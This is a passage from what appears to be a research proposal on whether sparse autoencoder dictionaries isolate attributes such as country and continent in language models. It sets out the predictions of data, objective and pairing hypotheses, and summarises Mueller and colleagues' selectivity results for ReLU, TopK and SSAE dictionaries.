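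DAS and raw neurons should be the baselines, trained on the same pairs for the same number of passes. A dictionary with random directions would show how much the mask can achieve without learned latents. The evaluation is feasible, since Karvonen and colleagues report that RAVEL takes about 45 minutes per dictionary on one consumer graphics card, or roughly two days for 60 dictionaries.

### What each view predicts

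If the data view is right, training on attribute prompts should work better than training on general text under every loss. The gain should be largest for variables that are rare in web text, such as the carry in addition, and for small dictionaries, where latents are scarce. Pairing the same sentences should add little.

If the objective is the limiting factor, dictionaries trained on attribute prompts should still fall well short of DAS. Changing the loss should matter more than changing the text, though no loss in the grid refers to a particular variable, so none may close the gap. In wide dictionaries, narrow data should also lower isolation scores while cause scores stay high, because latents for combinations replace separate ones, and this pattern would be hard to explain otherwise.

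The paired view predicts that training on pairs will give different results from training on attribute prompts, even though both use the same sentences. The benefit should mainly be better isolation, and only for attributes that sometimes change separately within the pairs. Continent is a good check because nearly every pair of cities on different continents also differs in country. If paired training separated continent from country as well as it separated language from country, something other than the pairing would probably be responsible.

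A large interaction between the data and the loss would count against the simple form of all three views. For example, if TopK helped only on attribute prompts, the data view would hold for TopK but not for the vanilla loss.

### Parts of the experiment already run

In December 2025, Mueller and colleagues ran a partial version of this test in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 382,000 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained several types of SAE, including the SSAE of Joshi and colleagues, on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds. They compared these SAEs with public general dictionaries, raw neurons and linear probes.

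Mueller and colleagues had expected the narrow dictionaries to match the four concepts better than the general ones, but the best of them did only about as well, measured by the correlation between latents and concepts. The SSAE beat the general dictionary on Pythia but not on Gemma. Results differed substantially between types of SAE. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a large enough general dataset may make concept-specific data unnecessary.

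They also steered the latent that best matched each concept and measured selectivity, the size of its effect on that concept divided by its total effect on the others. With only weakly correlated concepts in the training data, the averages were:

| Trained on the generated sentences | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE, difference vectors | 0.29 | 0.37 |

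A score below 1 means that the unintended effects together outweigh the intended one. TopK was more selective than ReLU on both models, and training on differences did worse than TopK on both. This supports the view that the loss matters, but the comparison did not hold sparsity fixed. On Pythia, about 45 per cent of the ReLU SAE's latents were active at a time, compared with 2.4 per cent for TopK and 0.2 per cent for the general dictionary. The SSAE also used a different layer. Selecting latents by correlation is another weakness.

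Two studies from 2026 address other parts of this question. Ghosh and Mathai crossed data samples with losses and used a causal test, but only within web text. *From Directions to Regions* used attribute prompts and MIB's interventions, but with a mixture model instead of an SAE.
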